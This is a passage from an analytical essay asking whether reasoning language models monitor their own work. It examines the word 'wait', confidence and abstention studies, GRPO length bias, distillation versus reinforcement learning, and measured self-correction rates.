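It is harder to decide whether a model that rereads its own text is engaged in metacognition. A person who rereads her sum and finds a slip is surely checking her own work, and a reasoning model does much of its thinking in the trace, so rereading the trace could count as the same kind of checking. But a model that finds "18 × 5" and "80" inconsistent has detected a fact about arithmetic, and it would detect the same fact in anyone's working. Carruthers and Williams make a similar point about the attention system, which monitors what perceptions and memories represent without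 representing the perceptions and memories themselves.

Apart from small numerical differences, a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far. The model would be in the same state whether it produced "80" itself or someone typed it into the trace, so it has no separate memory of having made the slip. But its activations also include the results of its processing just before "80", where it may have given "90" a higher probability. Later steps can draw on much of that processing, which a different model reading the same words would not have. If "Wait" depends only on what any competent reader could work out from the text, the mechanism is public in Hampton's sense and the case for calling it metacognition is weak. If it also depends on the model's earlier processing, reading the text becomes harder to distinguish from using a confidence signal.

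The case against response competition is that it resembles the blurred image from Nagel's discussion, which loses influence without anything evaluating it. In the calculation above, "Wait" gained probability only because "Now" lost it, and no process used the weakness of "Now" as information. But w works as a threshold, since with w at 1, "Wait" becomes likelier than "Now" when the score of "Now" drops below 1. Whether this competition meets the third condition depends on how w got its value. If training raised w to that level because weak continuations tended to go with errors, the condition is met, because the arrangement exists due to the information in those scores. The condition fails if w merely reflects how often people write "wait".

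### First-order and second-order confidence

The neuroscientists Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw draw a related distinction between two models of confidence. In a first-order model, the evidence that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. In a second-order model, a partly separate process evaluates the answer and may use other information. If there are two possible answers and a first-order system always picks the better supported one, its confidence in that answer can fall to 50% but no lower. It therefore needs new evidence to conclude that it was wrong, whereas a second-order system can reach that conclusion without any.

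Language models complicate this because a program draws their tokens at random. If "90" had a probability of 70% and "80" had 20%, the program could still draw "80", and a first-order measure would show that "80" had less support than "90". But the model would need a separate evaluation or further calculation to catch a slip that it wrote with near certainty.

First-order confidence could satisfy the working conditions if another process uses it to decide whether to revise. A second-order signal would be stronger evidence of procedural metacognition, because response competition alone could not produce it.

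Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used a version of the opt-out test to look for effects of both confidence and problem cues. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that answers without a long trace, first chose among four answers to each of 1,000 factual questions. It then received the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain, which it chose 56.6% of the time. The researchers measured confidence in the first round from the probability of the chosen answer, corrected to match the model's actual accuracy. This confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or features of its wording did, which counts against problem cues as the explanation for abstaining.

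It does not count against response competition, because the fifth option competed with the four answers just as the dolphin's third paddle competed with the other two, and an answer with only a small lead would lose more easily to an added option. The steering experiment has the same problem. The researchers changed how often Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained, from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other. They made their steering vector by comparing questions on which the best answer beat abstention by a wide margin with questions on which the margin was narrow. Adding this vector might directly favour answering over abstaining, without changing any estimate of whether the answer is right.

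Another measurement by Kumaran and colleagues is harder to explain by competition. In a separate run, they showed each of four models its own earlier answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. In all four models, these ratings predicted abstention even after the researchers controlled for the answer's probability, although the ratings were a poorer guide to correctness. Something besides the strength of the leading answer therefore seems to affect abstention. The researchers call this pattern consistent with second-order confidence but do not claim it as proof. Moreover, they studied abstention, a single choice that the prompt offered, and a model that writes "Wait" halfway through a calculation may be doing something else.

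### Learned by reward

A behaviour taught by reward may still be metacognitive. Hampton notes that an animal might learn to press a paddle when a light comes on or when its memory of an image is weak, and he sees no reason to expect different rules of learning in the two cases. In the second case, reward has taught the animal to use a private state. The argument over associative models can leave the impression that declining hard trials is not really metacognitive if reward taught it. People reason the same way when they dismiss a model's "wait" as something that training happened to reward.

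Proust treats monitoring as something thinkers learn and divides that learning into three parts. An exam candidate, for example, has to learn how well she generally does on a type of question, how to tell whether she is likely to be right on a given question, and how sure she should be before she risks a penalty. In Proust's view, external rewards bear most directly on the third part, while the other two also depend on internal feedback from how the thinking goes. In experiments Proust cites, people changed how readily they answered when the payoffs changed, but still ranked the items in the same order of confidence.

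This account applies only partly to reasoning models. In Proust's account, learning compares confidence with success, but DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero was entirely external and made no such comparison. Such a reward could favour writing "Wait" when confidence is low, if that led to more correct answers. It could also favour writing "Wait" after every finished sum, since that would catch some errors too. In a successful attempt at the pencil problem, a finished sum, a two-digit product and low confidence might all occur just before "Wait", and a reward for the final answer would not distinguish between them.

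## What training rewards, and where revising comes from

Some simple arithmetic shows how much more an outcome reward favours checking only the doubtful answers than checking everything.

### When a check pays

Suppose a model has reached an answer that is right with probability p, and it can either stop or check. A check repairs a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. It also uses tokens, at a cost c in the same units as the reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, checking changes the expected reward by

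gain = (1 − p)f − pb − c

Take f = 0.3 and b = 0.01, and ignore the cost for now. At p = 0.5, a check gains 0.15 − 0.005 = 0.145. At p = 0.99 it loses 0.0069, because there is almost nothing to repair and a small chance of doing damage. The gain is zero when

p = (f − c) ÷ (f + b)

which is about 0.97 with no cost and 0.90 with a cost of 0.02. Checking pays below that point and not above it.

Now suppose that half of the model's answers are shaky (p = 0.5) and half are nearly certain (p = 0.99). These are the average rewards:

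| Policy | No cost | Cost of 0.02 per check |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.7450 | 0.7450 |
| Check everything | 0.8141 | 0.7941 |
| Check only the shaky answers | 0.8175 | 0.8075 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from checking at all. Choosing what to check adds only about 0.003 when there is no penalty on tokens, and about 0.013 when there is one. Without the penalty, an experimenter would need about 25,000 attempts under each checking policy before a difference of 0.003 equalled one standard error. Long training runs contain more attempts than that, so the advantage could still have some effect, but an outcome reward alone barely favours monitoring over indiscriminate checking, and adding a length penalty favours it more.

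This conclusion depends heavily on b, the chance of spoiling a right answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that language models checking and correcting their own work repaired 10.8% of wrong answers and broke 3.9% of right ones. With those values in the example above, checking everything would gain nothing, and choosing what to check would be worth about 0.019 even if token use were not penalized. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) reports a repair rate of 6.8% and a damage rate of 8.1% on FinQA, a set of financial questions. At those rates, revising raises accuracy only when p is below about 0.46. On three such datasets, revising selectively beat revising everything by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

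These rates come from separate rounds of revision on finished answers, and a check in the middle of a trace may do less damage. The rates may also be inaccurate. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that some apparent repairs only change the format, letting the grading program find an answer it had missed.

The example also assumes that f and b are the same for every answer, and that the selective model identifies the shaky answers perfectly. A noisy signal would give a smaller advantage. But even a perfectly selective model might not be monitoring itself. If the shaky answers all came from hard questions and the safe ones from easy questions, the model could get the whole advantage from problem cues. Monitoring adds to that advantage only where attempts at the same question differ in reliability.

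Reasoning traces contain a lot of checking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classified the steps that reasoning models wrote on four mathematics benchmarks and found that often about a third or more were reflective. These steps were not reliably more frequent on harder problems. A reward that hardly penalises needless checks could produce this pattern, but models might also be checking where they are uncertain, which may not match the benchmark's difficulty levels.

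### How GRPO treats long attempts

Developers can deliberately penalize length by reducing the reward with each additional token. Token limits also penalize length, since an attempt that runs out of tokens before it answers usually gets no reward. But the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero partly encourages longer responses.

This algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), divides the score that each token receives by the number of tokens in the attempt. Liu and colleagues point out that this division introduces a bias. In the earlier example, a correct attempt scored +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Here is the weight that each token would receive:

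| | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempt | +0.00173 | +0.000173 |
| Wrong attempt | −0.00058 | −0.000058 |

GRPO favors short attempts when the answer is right, because they receive more encouragement per token, and long attempts when the answer is wrong, because they receive a smaller penalty per token. If a model makes a mistake in a 1,000-token attempt and then writes "wait" for another 9,000 tokens without finding it, the penalty per token is a tenth of what it would have been.

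Liu and colleagues made Dr. GRPO by removing this division by length and a second division that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Traces grew longer under both as rewards rose, so the bias does not explain all of the growth. But ordinary GRPO kept lengthening traces after rewards began improving more slowly, while Dr. GRPO did not. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers to test problems much shorter. The researchers found the same division by length in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose mathematical definition does not include it. DAPO, a later method, gives every token equal weight, but *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes such corrections as only partial.

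Reasoning traces that grow longer during training are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to check its work. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) cites an analysis of ten base models in which longer responses and verification did not reliably emerge together.

### Revising before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that already appears in some attempts. The output of DeepSeek-V3-Base already contains "wait" and "Aha", so R1-Zero's training did not have to introduce them. The company Essential AI looked for the ability to recover from mistakes even earlier, during pre-training, when a model only learns to predict ordinary text.

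*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes tests of 40 partly trained versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on six kinds of task. The researchers gave each version reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," and let the model continue. It recovered from at least one error the researchers had planted in 231 of the 240 combinations of version and task, and from at least one of its own errors in 154. A single recovery is a low bar, because most of the test sets contained hundreds or thousands of questions.

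As pre-training continued, accuracy on tasks with planted errors rose with the logarithm of the computing power used, and the correlation averaged 0.76 across the tasks. When the errors were the model's own, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. Yet the models became steadily more likely to write that something was wrong with their own reasoning, so they learned to announce mistakes sooner than they learned to fix them. The comparison between planted errors and the models' own is somewhat unfair, because the researchers tested self-correction only on questions that every version of a given size had failed.

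The researchers supplied "Wait," themselves, so their main results show what a model can do after the word, not what leads it to write it. Models also recovered without the prompt, though less often. A model may also find a planted error just by reading, without any signal from its own processing.

What a model does before reinforcement learning affects what it learns from the training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores, but after the same training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen had already been verifying results and abandoning failing approaches before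 the training, while Llama had seldom done either.

To find out whether this difference mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that contained such behaviour, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left it at 30–35%, so extra tokens alone did not help. Most surprisingly, examples whose reasoning contained checks and changes of approach worked as well when every final answer was wrong as when the answers were correct.

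The experiment shows that reinforcement learning could make use of revising once it was present, even if the model had not first been trained on examples where revising led to the right answer. It doesn't show that the models needed only the outward form of checking, because an example with a wrong final answer can still contain good checks, such as noticing that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Countdown also makes it easy to benefit from indiscriminate checking. A check compares a number with the target, so it rarely spoils a right answer, and the model needs no estimate of its own reliability.

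Gandhi and colleagues also gave Llama extra pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these behaviours. It then learned about as well as Qwen, while a version trained on text that mostly lacked the behaviours improved little.

### What reinforcement learning does to "wait"

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models, including 18 cases in which reinforcement learning began from a base model that almost never wrote it. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed almost absent. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. The prompt format artificially lowered its starting score but not its final score. Other openers, such as "hmm" and "let me check",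 did not replace "wait".

These results are compatible with Gandhi's because a model can revise without writing that it is revising. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its Countdown attempts and tried one combination after another.

Most models learned to write "wait" from training data. OLMo-3 hardly used the word after ordinary pre-training, but wrote it about 4 times per 1,000 tokens after a later pre-training stage whose data included reasoning traces. Developers fine-tuned 14 other models on such traces, starting from base models that didn't use the word, and 13 of the 14 began using it.

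Reinforcement learning can still change what the word indicates. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences:

| | After an error | After correct steps | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

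The last column, d′, measures how well "wait" distinguishes errors from correct steps. It is z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the rates of the word after an error and after correct steps, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A word that was equally common after both would have a d′ of 0. Reinforcement learning raised d′, making "wait" a better sign of an error, even though the reward did not depend directly on the word. The word also became more common after correct steps, as one would expect if needless checks reduced the reward only slightly.

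This is good evidence against pure surface habit, since a fixed tendency to write "wait" in certain places would not distinguish the two versions so well. But it does not show that OLMo-3 uses an internal confidence signal, because the researchers inserted the errors into the text, where the model could find them by reading.

The effect also depends on how the training is done. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions to teach it to begin sentences with "Wait", and it then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO it no longer wrote the word, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also nearly disappeared when the researchers raised the token limit, so a tighter limit was not the reason. In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), a different Qwen model started with 3.6 reflective words per response and ended with 0.8, 2.2 or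 7.5, depending on which of three training signals it received. The number of such words a finished model writes may therefore be better evidence of how it was trained than of how often it is unsure.

### A direction that the base model already had

The experiments so far compare texts, but *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the origin of backtracking in the activations. It compares Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on R1's traces.

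They collected 300 traces from the distilled model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the original Llama over the same traces and recorded its activations in layer 10 of 32, at positions 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. These positions usually cover the start of the preceding sentence, before the word "wait" appears. They subtracted the average activation over the traces in general from these activations to get a steering vector for the moments before a backtrack.

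Adding this vector to the distilled model's activations as it wrote made it produce many more backtracking words. Adding it to the original Llama had no such effect, although the vector came from that model's own activations. A second vector, built from the distilled model's activations, worked about equally well in the distilled model and also had no such effect on the original. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Both models therefore seem to represent much the same thing at these moments, but only the distilled model responds to it by backtracking.

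The layer-10 vector apparently represents something more abstract than a higher score for "wait" in the model's output, and later processing turns it into a backtrack. Ward and colleagues compared the vector with the directions that directly raise the scores of "wait" and "but", and found no significant match. Vectors from later layers did match those directions, but they were worse at causing backtracking.

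The direction need not represent doubt. It could represent having just finished an approach, or a type of sentence that R1 often followed with "wait". The first working condition for procedural metacognition would require the direction to be stronger after wrong steps than after right ones, which Ward and colleagues did not test. The original Llama also formed the direction while reading a trace that another model had written, so at least part of the information was available from the text alone.

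The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. In ordinary traces, the researchers found it in many places where no backtrack followed, and found backtracks where it was absent. They suggest that it is one of several cues the model combines. Adding random noise to the activations also made "wait" somewhat more frequent, though far less than adding their vector did. The experiment cannot show whether noise flattens the model's predictions and so makes "wait" more likely, as response competition would predict, or whether the model detects that its processing has been disturbed.

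These results come from one modestly sized model, and the researchers measured backtracking mostly by counting "wait" and "hmm". The results are good evidence that fine-tuning connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite related work by Venhoff and colleagues, who argue that base models already have the basic reasoning abilities and that reasoning models learn when to use them.

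### Copying traces and learning from one's own mistakes

DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled Llama, so the connection that Ward and colleagues found must have come from copying alone. This complicates the natural assumption that models pick up habits by copying but learn to monitor themselves through reinforcement learning.

Copying trains the student to assign a higher probability to each next token in the teacher's trace. Where the teacher wrote "Wait" because its calculation had gone wrong, the student learns to predict "Wait" from whatever information it has at that point. That might include a signal of its own uncertainty, if the two models tend to struggle in the same places. But the student is training on the teacher's calculation and not making its own mistakes, so nothing teaches it to connect "Wait" with its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model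 writes the attempts itself, and its reward depends on the errors it makes.

A chemistry experiment shows how closely a student model can follow its teacher's style. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. Before training, every one of its traces contained a backtracking phrase. The researchers then fine-tuned it on traces from a stronger model, Kimi K3, only 11% of which contained such a phrase. Afterward, 13% of Qwen's traces contained one, and its accuracy had risen from 1.2% to 31.0%. Further training on its own successful attempts and on comparisons between right and wrong ones raised accuracy to 42.8%, but the share of traces with a backtracking phrase rose only to 15%.

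Kimi K3 was given the correct product before it wrote each trace, so it had little need to revise. The student learned the same confident style without having the answer. When the researchers asked the student to consider alternatives, its backtracking phrases became 2.4 times as frequent but its accuracy did not improve, which fits the surface-habit explanation very well.

In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers. They trained one by imitation of traces with explicit corrections and the other by reinforcement learning. On three-digit by six-digit multiplication, the reinforcement-learning version scored 90% and the imitation version 49%. On three-digit by nine-digit multiplication, the scores were 34% and 0%.

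To explain the gap, Zhao and colleagues separated three quantities: the chance s that an attempt is right, the chance k that the model keeps a right answer, and the chance r that it rejects a wrong one and tries again. If these stay constant from one attempt to the next, the final accuracy is

accuracy = sk ÷ (1 − s(1 − k) − (1 − s)r)

Suppose that a model's attempts succeed 20% of the time and that it always keeps a right answer. If it never rejects a wrong one, its final accuracy is 20%. If it rejects half of them, its accuracy rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 33%. On products of unfamiliar lengths, the reinforcement-learning version still rejected 40–60% of its wrong answers, while the imitation version's rejection rate fell towards zero. Both kept most of their right answers.

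This comes closer to showing monitoring than a count of "wait" does, because the reinforcement-learning model treated its own right and wrong answers differently. But it may have done so by recalculating rather than by sensing that the first calculation was unreliable.

Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the difference. Calculating a product can take hundreds of tokens, while deciding whether to stop or retry can take only a few, so a training method that sums a penalty over every token mainly shapes the calculation. They prove this for a penalty on drifting from an earlier version of the model and extend it by analogy to imitation. The analogy seems loose to the extent that reward also acts on every token of the calculation.

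Experiments on OLMo-3 also suggest a less sharp contrast. In Kou and colleagues' error test, this time counting every revision marker, the base model had a d′ of 0.57. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised it to 1.09. A version trained by imitation and then on preferences between responses had a d′ of 0.82 before any reinforcement learning and 1.02 after it. In a 32-billion-parameter model given the same kind of preparation, reinforcement learning lowered d′ slightly, from 0.97 to 0.86. Most developers now fine-tune on traces first, so much of their models' sensitivity to errors may come from text that other models wrote.

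Reinforcement learning may also improve revisions without improving the judgment behind them. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that draws a picture, inspects it and redraws it up to three times. After reinforcement learning, among pictures that at first did not meet the request, the share that resembled successful ones rose from 34% to 62% over the three rounds. After imitation training, it rose only from 36% to 42%. Measurements of the model's activations suggested that reinforcement learning had taught it to choose the changes that worked from those it could already make, without giving it a new way of judging its pictures.

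## How often revising corrects an error

Estimates of how often reasoning models correct themselves differ enormously, mainly because researchers count different things. Some count words such as "wait". Others ask a second language model to judge the trace, either one step at a time, as in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, or as a whole, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used a language model only to locate each answer proposal in a trace, and then compared successive answers. Here is what each method would find in the pencil problem, next to a published result:

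| What the researchers count | Pencil problem | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| The word "wait" | 2 | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think: about 21 in a 5,000-token trace |
| Steps that comment on the reasoning | 2 or 3 of 7 | *Self-Verification Dilemma*: often a third or more |
| Traces with a change of strategy | Probably yes | d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro: 6.31% |
| Changes from one answer to the next | 0 of 1 | Kang and colleagues: under 10% |

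These figures are compatible because the studies counted different things. The judge in *Self-Verification Dilemma* counted any step in which the model commented on its own reasoning, even if it only wrote that it should check something. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's judge looked for both a cue phrase and a real change of plan, such as switching from completing the square to factoring. Kang and colleagues' method ignores everything before the first answer, so in the pencil problem it would miss the only real correction, from 800 to 810, which the model made before proposing an answer.

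The models also differ. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained small models and capped their output on mathematics at 750 tokens. Both of the other studies included Qwen3-8B, which averages more than 10,000 tokens per problem on Kang and colleagues' benchmarks.

The measured rate of revision depends on the method, even within a single set of traces. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found a cue phrase in 1.2% of mathematics traces from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, while their judge identified a shift of strategy in 0.3%. Only 0.08% met their strict definition of an "aha moment", which also requires that earlier versions of the model failed on the problem and that traces with a shift do better than average. However, their main results put the judge's figure at 2.2% for the same model and temperature. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 traces, but pairs of annotators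 agreed with each other only 70% of the time, so it is not easy for people to say what counts as a shift. Answers are easier to identify, and human checkers accepted about 94% of the 426 that Kang and colleagues asked them to review.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang and colleagues ran eight open models (7 billion to 685 billion parameters) on five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 traces from each. They call the text between two successive answers a reflection. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

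The 2% figure understates how often models correct their wrong answers, because most reflections start from an answer that is already right. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem, each with a first answer and five reflections that each propose another, for 500 reflections in total. If 81 of the first answers are right and the model corrects 4 of the other 19, only 0.8% of its reflections correct an error, but it has corrected 21% of its wrong first answers.

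The detailed results allow a similar calculation for Qwen3-8B. The fourth column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. The gain is net of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones, so the model corrected at least this share of its wrong first answers.

| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong answers repaired (net) | Answers per trace |
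|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 3.7 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 5.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 6.9 |

Six of the eight models proposed more answers per trace on MATH-500, the easiest set, than on either year of AIME. Kang and colleagues find this counterintuitive and conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. But in the table, Qwen3-8B appears to reflect most where reflection is most likely to correct a wrong answer. On the hardest problems, it may be unable to improve on its first answer, however much it reflects. Whether the corrections justify the extra tokens is a separate question, about overthinking, that remains open.

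The 67% is probably too high. If the extraction program misreads about 6% of answers, many of the 7.8% of first answers on MATH-500 that count as wrong could be correct answers it misread, and the model would seem to repair mistakes it never made. A more direct test is to stop the model at its first answer. When Kang and colleagues did this to Qwen3-8B, using a small detector model to spot the answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and on MATH-500 from 97.4% to 94.4%. The detector also makes mistakes, and some of the loss may come from stopping too early. Still, the loss is close to the 3.5 points the model gained by reflecting without interruption, so the benefit is probably real.

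*REIN* (2026), which describes a way to train models to reflect and abstain, reports similar figures for a different system. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 correct drafts wrong (0.9%), a net accuracy gain of about 1.9 percentage points.

Corrections may be more common before the first answer, where Kang and colleagues' method does not measure them. *FoE* (2026) inserted prompts into traces to signal that something was wrong. Before the first solution, the models corrected the error in 67.1% of cases, changed the wording but kept the faulty logic in 32.4%, and refused to correct anything in 0.5%. After the first solution, fake corrections and refusals dominated, and the models also reflected less often and less deeply without prompting.

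### What models learn from traces with more reflection

If reflections so rarely change the answer, it is puzzling that training on them helps. Kang and colleagues took traces in which DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B had proposed the correct answer more than six times, and made six training sets by cutting the traces off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trimmed each set to 28 million tokens and fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each one.

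With the Qwen3-8B traces, models trained on six answers per trace scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference, and larger gains from reflection accounted for 0.3. With the DeepSeek-R1 traces, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflection for 1.15.

Kang and colleagues suggest that reflections show the student model several ways of solving the same problem. The student might also have learned to check its work more before committing to an answer, and any errors it caught that way would raise its first-answer accuracy. But it used about as many tokens to reach its first answer as before, so it can't have added many checks unless it saved tokens elsewhere.

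Training on examples of successful correction also didn't teach the models to correct themselves. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces in which a wrong answer became a right one, from none to all. Whatever the share, after training Llama followed a wrong answer with a right one about 5% of the time, and Qwen about 4%.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and the gain from reflecting by 0.3 and 0.1. The changes in the gain from reflecting slightly understate how much the models improved at revising, because better first answers leave fewer errors to repair. For example, if a model's first-answer accuracy rises from 60% to 68% and reflection still adds 3 points, its net repair rate rises from 7.5% to 9.4%. Even so, reinforcement learning mainly improved these models'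 first answers.

### Is a check that confirms the answer wasted?

Most checks by reasoning models find nothing wrong. *Self-Verification Dilemma* distinguishes reflective steps that re-check an earlier result from those that rethink the approach. For Qwen3-8B, re-checks made up 40–58% of the reflective steps, and about 85–95% of those re-checks confirmed the earlier result.

That is roughly what good checking would look like. A perfect checker that examined steps of which 95% were correct would confirm 95% of them. A confirmation is informative if the check would probably have failed had the answer been wrong. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, and a check catches a fraction d of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. After the answer passes, the probability that it is right is

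p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p = 0.8 and d = 0.5, passing one check raises the probability that the answer is correct from 80% to about 89%, and passing a second, independent check raises it to 94%. But if the model repeats the same calculation with the same misunderstanding, d is close to zero for that mistake, so passing the check barely raises the probability.

Confirmation rates therefore cannot show whether checks are useful unless we also know how often wrong answers pass. On AIME 2024, nearly all of Qwen3-8B's wrong first answers stayed wrong, even though its traces contained about three further answers on average, so checking caught very little there. It apparently caught much more on MATH-500.

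Some checks seem unnecessary. *Self-Verification Dilemma* describes a system that detects when a model begins a re-check and looks up how similar re-checks turned out. If they rarely found an error, the system inserts a short text telling the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer cut token use by 29.9% but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Models therefore seem able to skip many checks without losing accuracy, but not all of them. This fits the earlier calculation that an outcome reward barely discourages needless checks.

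### Changes of strategy

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reached a more damaging conclusion, that changes of strategy usually accompany failure. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with GRPO and saved copies during training. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, worked on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one out. At each of 20 points in training, it attempted every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, settings that control how randomly it chooses tokens.

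In mathematics, 14% of this model's traces with a shift ended in a right answer, compared with 33% of those without one. On the crossword clues, accuracy was higher with a shift, 20% against 10%, although shifts were rare there. Across all three tasks, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without, but these combined figures are misleading because the model shifted most often on Rush Hour and solved practically none of those puzzles. Rush Hour accounts for about 83% of all its traces with a shift.

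The gap in mathematics also appeared in the larger models, and it did not become an advantage as training went on. But training lasted at most 1,000 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether shifts become useful in a model that has learned much more.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1. Their tables show shifts in about 5% of its mathematics traces, and R1 was right in 20% of the traces with a shift and 54% of those without. (Their main text gives much lower shift rates for R1, between 0 and 0.25%.) Something seems to have lowered R1's accuracy in these tests, since a later version got 95% of its first answers right on the same problems in the tests by Kang and colleagues. If the cause was a limit on length, as for the smaller models, changing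 strategy would be especially harmful, because the tokens spent on the abandoned approach would not be available for the new one.

### Does revising cause failure, or does trouble cause revising?

A model that revised only after making a mistake would also be less accurate on the attempts it revised. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and makes a mistake in 200 of them. The other 800 attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time. Without revision, the 200 would do so 10% of the time, but the model notices every mistake and revises, which raises this to 20%. Accuracy is then 20% on revised attempts and 90% on the rest, even though revising raised overall accuracy from 74% to 76%.

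D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro partly address this with problem fixed effects, which compare attempts at the same problem. In mathematics, this shrinks the smallest model's gap from 18.4 to 8.3 points, so more than half of the gap arose because shifts are more common on problems the model tends to get wrong. On the crossword clues, the apparent benefit falls from 10.5 to 3.3 points and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

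The remaining 8.3-point gap could exist even if shifting did no harm. In the example above, the gap would be just as large if all 1,000 attempts were at the same problem. Some attempts contain a slip and others don't, and monitoring would have to respond to that difference. A model with good monitoring should therefore still show a gap after this adjustment, as would a model whose shifts were harmful.

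They also separated traces by entropy, averaged over the whole response. Among the fifth of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, accuracy was 7.4 points lower with a shift, but after adjustment the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Among the rest, accuracy was clearly lower with a shift, by 22.9 points. These results don't establish that shifts are harmful when the model is otherwise doing well, because average entropy is an imperfect measure of how much trouble an attempt was in. It includes text written after the shift, which the shift can affect, and it can miss confident mistakes.

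Their second-attempt results support the selection explanation. They ran each problem again with an added sentence asking the model to reconsider. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0, accuracy on the first attempt was 20% with a shift and 65% without. On the second attempt, the same two groups scored 26% and 67%. Unless the model was building on its first attempt, a shift in that attempt is unlikely to have caused the second gap, so most of that gap probably exists because the problems in the shift group were harder for the model.

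*Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) also found that models retract steps and change direction more often on questions they are likely to get wrong. It used the number of such moments, detected from the model's attention to earlier text, to choose which training questions to label with correct answers. A model trained with labels on 29.3% of the questions did better than one trained with labels on all of them. Frequent retraction is evidently a useful sign that a model is likely to answer incorrectly, whether or not it contributes to the error.

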